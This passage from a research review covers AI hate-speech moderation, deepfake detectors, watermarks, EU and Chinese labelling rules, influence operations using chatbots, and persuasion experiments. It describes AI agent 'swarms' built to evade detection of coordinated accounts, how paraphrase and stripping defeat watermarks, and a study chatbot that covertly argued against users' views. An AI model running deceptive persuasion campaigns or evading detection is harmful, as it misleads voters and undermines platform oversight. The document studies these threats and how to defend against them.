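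Trained classifiers scored around 80 out of 100 on the kind of data they had learned from, but up to 54 points lower on other datasets. For a platform with no labelled examples of its own, an LLM is the better starting point.

It is also cheap. Sol cost $1.18 per 1,000 texts, Luna 12 cents and Jev about 3 cents, while the human reviewers in the Twitter simulation would cost $600 per 1,000. At these prices, checking all 375 million tweets and retweets from the audited day would cost about $45,000 with Luna. Checking that many every day for a year would cost about $16 million with Luna and $160 million with Sol. Real bills would be higher, because HateCheck's texts are short and have no images. Even so, a large platform can now afford to have an LLM read everything, though it would still need people to check the posts the LLM flags.

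*xList-Hate* (2026) found that different LLMs often disagree markedly about the same post. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) also found large gaps between moderation models, and weak results on subtle hate and implicit racial and gender bias. Two platforms with identical rules can therefore make different decisions about the same borderline post if they use models from different suppliers.

Editing the policy in an LLM's prompt does not always change its moderation decisions to match. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same texts under different rules. One rule prohibited harmful intent and another prohibited usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to get away with murder shows harmful intent but contains no instructions,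 yet Llama 3.1 marked such a question unsafe under both rules. When a text broke only one of the two rules, the models got both verdicts right in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

A weakness of that study is that its reference verdicts came from scores another LLM assigned. In a check of 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with 82% to 98% of these verdicts, depending on the rule. Paschalides and colleagues found something similar with human labels. Adding a dataset's own definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts, but agreement with the labels improved significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons and worsened significantly in another 8. Those comparisons covered Jev and other specialised or small models, and GPT-6 Sol might follow definitions better.

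Moderation models may do better with examples than with definitions. Mazzoni and Failla found that the model Jev generally chose the right rule more often when its input included similar posts that moderators had already ruled on. The benefit was less consistent for Laya, another model of the same type. If the approach holds up, a platform that changes its rules will still need some cases decided under the new rules, but far fewer than it would need to train a classifier.

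### Detecting synthetic images and video

Detectors for synthetic media classify files by how they were made. They learn the statistical traces that known generators leave, such as unnatural textures or small inconsistencies between video frames. A new generator leaves different traces, so a detector can fail on it without warning. Detectors also learn accidental shortcuts. If the fakes in a training set differ from the real photographs in resolution or compression, a detector can score well by using that difference, which disappears once a social network recompresses the files.

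*DF26* (2026) compared two leading video detectors' scores on an established test with their scores on clips from new generators. The score is the chance, in percent, that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50 is no better than guessing. One detector's score fell from 94.3 to 49.8 and the other's from 92.3 to 63.1.

Detectors also do poorly on content from real feeds. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of fakes that people shared on social media during 2024. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their score on a similar scale, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the commercial products did much worse than advertised.

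Some newer detectors generalise better to generators they were not trained on. *UniGADD* (2026) withheld one generator at a time from training and reports that accuracy stayed high on the missing one. That is encouraging, but future generators are a harder test, because every withheld generator was already in the researchers' collection and belonged to one of its two broad families. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) warns that deepfake benchmark scores keep rising without a matching improvement in detecting the fakes in circulation.

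### Watermarks and provenance metadata

Developers can mark AI output when they generate it, which avoids having to guess later whether AI made it. Marks matter most for text, because a short post offers few other clues. OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text in 2023, citing low accuracy.

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among many candidates. In a well-known watermarking scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then nudges the model towards green tokens. Anyone with the key can recompute the splits and count the green tokens. Unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, and the chance of it containing 140 or more is less than one in 100 million.

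A 20-token post with the same share of green tokens has 14, and unmarked text reaches that count by chance about 6% of the time. That false-positive rate makes the test useless on a platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day. Rewriting the text also replaces many of the green tokens. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) rates this scheme as fragile to paraphrase and says that Google's SynthID, a related watermark, needs long text.

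Image watermarks hold up better because a picture has far more room to hide a signal. The same survey lists SynthID's image version as surviving more than 99% of common edits. But a watermark helps only if the generator adds one, and *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes that practice as limited but growing.

Provenance metadata is a record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how it has been edited. A camera or image generator creates the record and signs it cryptographically so that software can detect tampering. The main standard comes from C2PA, a coalition whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Since 2023, Leica has sold a camera that attaches such records. LeCun preferred verifying legitimate content to detecting fakes, and provenance metadata is close to what he had in mind.

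The signature makes the record hard to forge, but anyone can remove the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it, and that a file without one may be genuine or AI-made. Treating missing metadata as suspicious would require provenance tools on genuine content too, according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026). Nearly every real photograph would look suspicious until most cameras, editing programs and platforms supported the standard.

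### Whether platforms show the labels

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how well platforms read these marks. In September 2026 they made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable marks. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. An earlier test by the publication Indicator found that Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads and TikTok about a third. The two tests used different files, but that probably doesn't explain such a large improvement at Instagram.

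The platforms also stripped most of the metadata from the files they published, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools use survived. This suggests that watermarks work better than metadata for material that people download and repost.

Labelling was worse on posts already in circulation. The team searched for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump" and examined 400 of the results by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated or altered scenes that viewers could take for genuine. Only 14, or 33%, had a platform label. Across all the deepfakes in the study with view counts, the median was 160,000 views. The sample of 43 is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes, since five posts in which they found no clear signs of AI carried a platform's AI label. Still, the gap between 61% and 33% makes sense if many creators remove the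 marks or use tools that add none.

In May 2026, YouTube introduced an internal detection system to label videos without relying only on marks. The share of labelled videos rose sharply among uploads from the third quarter. Creators can remove a label based on this system's output, but not one based on a more reliable signal. This protects creators from false accusations but also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels.

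Even perfect labels would show only how a picture was made, not whether it is accurate. An AI-generated diagram can be accurate, while a genuine photograph of one war with a caption about another is disinformation that no AI label will catch. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) makes the same distinction between the history of a file and the truth of what it depicts. Labels can mislead people who confuse the two. Studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that AI labels can make people doubt true claims and can make unlabelled fakes more believable.

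### Labelling rules in the EU and China

Governments have nevertheless begun to require labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that they did so. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the extension did not cover deepfake disclosure. The extension has expired, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

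The EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which may include many of those who post deepfakes. Article 50 also does not require platforms to read the marks on AI-made content. The Digital Services Act lists labelling as one way a large platform can reduce risks, but does not strictly require it.

Early evidence on compliance is better for the companies that make the tools than for those who publish the results. Nine of the ten tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tried added machine-readable marks, even before the extension had expired, while the tenth, Luma, added only a visible watermark. But in their hand-checked sample, only 31 of 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts had a visible disclosure in the image or video itself, and in 14 of those the disclosure was just a small Gemini logo in a corner. Posts without a disclosure did not necessarily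 break the law, because the duty does not cover all such content or everyone who posts it.

China started earlier and put more of the burden on platforms. Its deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, require providers to mark AI-made content and to label it visibly where it could mislead the public. They also forbid people to remove the marks. Labelling measures in force since September 2025 require both visible labels and marks in the metadata, and platforms must check uploads for these marks. They label a post as AI-made if they find a mark, as possibly AI-made if they find none but the uploader declares the content AI-made, and as suspected AI content if they find only other traces of AI generation.

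Rijsbosch and colleagues included Kling, a generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, in their test, though they did not study platforms inside China. Kling's files carried both a metadata mark and a visible watermark, in line with the Chinese rules. Only one of the seven Kling uploads to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received a label.

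## How much AI-made disinformation has been found, and what it has done

Unreliable detectors and missing labels do more harm the more AI-made disinformation people see and believe. The evidence on this comes from AI companies' reports on the propagandists they caught, recent elections, and experiments in which people argued with chatbots.

### The forecast of cheap propaganda

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to sway opinion, often through fake accounts. Before LLMs, these operations needed many people. Staff wrote posts in languages they spoke imperfectly and reused text to save time, so odd grammar and identical wording helped investigators identify the accounts.

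*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) explained how LLMs could change this. The report grew out of an October 2021 workshop, a year before ChatGPT appeared. An LLM makes each message cheaper, so existing propagandists can post more and new groups can afford to start. It writes fluently in languages the operators barely know. It can also phrase the same claim differently every time, so software that searches for copied text has nothing to match.

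Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, extended the forecast to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They describe a "swarm" as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words, and adjust to how people respond. One operator could run thousands of these accounts. Platforms usually find coordinated fake accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, so agents with different slang, faces and posting hours would be harder to find.

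Much of the predicted harm comes from the number of fake accounts and articles, more than from any single persuasive lie. People take cues from what others seem to think, so a fringe view could look popular if many fake accounts repeated it. A swarm could also harass a journalist until she left public life, or fill the web with text that future LLMs learn from. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit, apparently to get them into LLM training data.

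The article is also relevant to LeCun's slogan about good AI and bad AI. Schroeder and colleagues argue that benevolent swarms could not simply cancel out malicious ones, because social media feeds often reward outrage and fear, and honest groups cannot use impersonation and deception. This is a good reason to doubt that counter-propaganda will win, but LeCun's claim was about detection, and Schroeder and colleagues want more AI for that too. They propose software that constantly searches for coordinated accounts without checking whether each post is true. That would avoid some of the difficulty of judging new claims, although they expect attackers to respond by imitating genuine grassroots campaigns.

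Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour limited influence campaigns and that AI can remove the limit, though they call the resulting harms conditional. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large campaign on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to it, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. If the main obstacle for such campaigns was finding an audience, cheaper labour will help them much less.

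### What AI companies have caught

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in 2024. Its investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that none of the operations relied on AI alone. AI helped them write more and translate better, but he thought the obstacle was still reaching people in a credible way.

OpenAI grades the reach of an operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for activity that stays on a single platform, to Category Six, for operations that provoke a government response or violence. None of the five operations in the first report scored above Category Two, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

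Some of the operations OpenAI found in 2026 did no better. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of such accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, invent American and Chinese immigrant personas, and produce code to automate logins, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). They also used it to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to stay hidden. Most of the posts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data drew little or no visible engagement, so OpenAI placed that activity in Category One.

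A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August was more elaborate. It centred on a fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", which published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to those experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for social media posts promoting the site, not for the articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, which requires some sign of reaching real audiences on several platforms. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

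The two operations OpenAI disclosed in October reached further. Russian operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who said they supported Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI said this appeared to be the widest-reaching operation it had found, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

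But AI contributed little to that success. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their bosses, and they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the work.

The Iranian operation is better evidence for the forecast. It invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, and small outlets around the world published almost 100 of them. Middle East Monitor, a British-based site, ran at least 21. Some of the others appeared in places where no editor reviews submissions, such as the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can post. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

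OpenAI found that placing stories in established outlets reached more people than running fake social media accounts. These stories are harder for platforms to moderate because classifiers can look for networks of suspicious accounts, but ordinary readers share articles from real publications in good faith. The editors who accept such articles are the ones in a position to stop them.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that Linvill co-wrote, examined a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using an LLM. With the LLM, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Because the experiment showed people the articles, it could not measure how many would have come across them otherwise.

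The companies' reports leave out a good deal. An AI company sees only what happens on its own systems, and operators use several. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that this Russian operation made its videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI (2025) also linked an actor it had previously disrupted to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. Models that people download and run on their own computers leave no record with any company. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and careless operators are easier to catch, so published cases such as the Russians who asked ChatGPT to draft memos to their superiors may not represent the most skilled operators.

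The published cases are therefore weak evidence of how many operations exist. They are better evidence of what propagandists find AI useful for, which so far has mostly been writing, translation and office work. A case Anthropic disclosed in 2025 came closer to a swarm. A commercial operator used Anthropic's model Claude to decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts.

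### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Researchers found little AI-made disinformation in the 2024 elections they studied, although The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) notes that experts had warned that 2024 would be the "first AI election". The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

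Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and judged that fakes similar to the deceptive ones could have been made without AI at modest cost.

These counts are minimums. The Turing Institute counted only cases that had gone viral, and Meta's figure depends on what its fact-checkers chose to examine and recognised as AI-made. The counts also probably miss AI-written text, which is much harder to identify than a fake video. Even so, all three reviews could hardly have produced such low figures if deepfakes had dominated the 2024 campaigns.

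AI was far more visible in the US midterms of November 2026, mostly in open advertising. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The $187 million was still less than 3% of all ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*, 2026).

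These sums show how quickly campaigns adopted AI tools, but they don't measure disinformation. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), an earlier count, covered 164 ads, including some that AI had only enhanced. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), so voters often had no way to know that AI had been used.

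The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories in conversation, but some still made images that supported false claims. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may well get a wrong answer.

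After the midterms, the commentator Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion and found almost none. Campaigns admitted that the AI ads had not worked very well. Some had also tried AI text conversations with voters, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges.

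He also reasons that effective AI ads should have helped Republicans beat their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is a poor test because polls go wrong for many reasons, and a voter whom an ad persuaded in September would already show up in an October poll. Ads that received less than 3% of the money could also have worked quite well without visibly shifting a national result. The text message figures are more informative because they show how few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

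### Is attention the bottleneck?

Sceptics of the AI threat would have predicted those reply rates. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about generative AI were overblown. It said that the internet already held more misinformation than anyone could read, and that a small minority who sought it out consumed most of it, so making more would change little. It added that false stories didn't need better production because crude ones already satisfied the people who wanted them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) made a similar case about elections.

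Simon has since accepted that chatbots are very good at persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he calls persuasion the "easy" part and says the difficulty is getting someone's attention. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. An LLM's words cost almost nothing, so the saving would be close to 100% if words were the main expense, but it is between a quarter and a half.

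The argument is stronger for websites and long articles that people must choose to read than for feeds, where recommendation algorithms determine what people see. The AI-made antisemitic posts that CyberWell collected and the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found both drew large audiences. Those researchers searched for striking material, so the typical AI-made post probably reaches far fewer people. But a swarm that replies under popular posts would reach the audience those posts already have.

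### What happens when people do listen

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of AI's persuasive power. The study included nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to either an AI or a human. The humans included world champion debaters, who had helped choose the topics, had been paid to prepare and could win £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another test, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

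The AI seems to have won because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

Worryingly, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

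*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans talked with an LLM that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The LLMs could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. As with hate speech, though, someone running a downloaded model can avoid such safeguards.

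Most of the effect in Hackenburg's study faded. Among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The study also used paid participants, whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers say these conditions would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

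A field experiment came closer to ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used a normal chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. On the underlying attitude scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert persuasion.

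The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument. The result supports Simon's view. People could use the persuasive chatbot for two months, but the subject had to come up by itself, so they may have had little exposure to the persuasion. An effect of one point could still decide a close election if it held across a whole electorate. But only a company whose chatbot millions of people use could attempt that, not a foreign propagandist with fake accounts.

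These experiments had participants argue with one chatbot, so they don't test the central fear about swarms, which is that a swarm would sway people by making many others appear to agree. They also don't measure harassment, which can silence its target without persuading anyone. The case against mass persuasion by AI is fairly strong for conversations but much less settled for fake crowds.

### What people fear

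The public is more worried about AI disinformation than the counts of AI fakes found in elections would justify. In a September 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information about the presidential election, and only about 20% were confident that technology companies would prevent the misuse of their platforms. Researchers found few influential fakes in that election.

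Such a poll measures expectations. People who have seen no deepfakes may worry because they have read about them, and people fooled by a fake do not know to report it. Worry can also do harm by giving voters a reason to dismiss genuine footage as AI-made.
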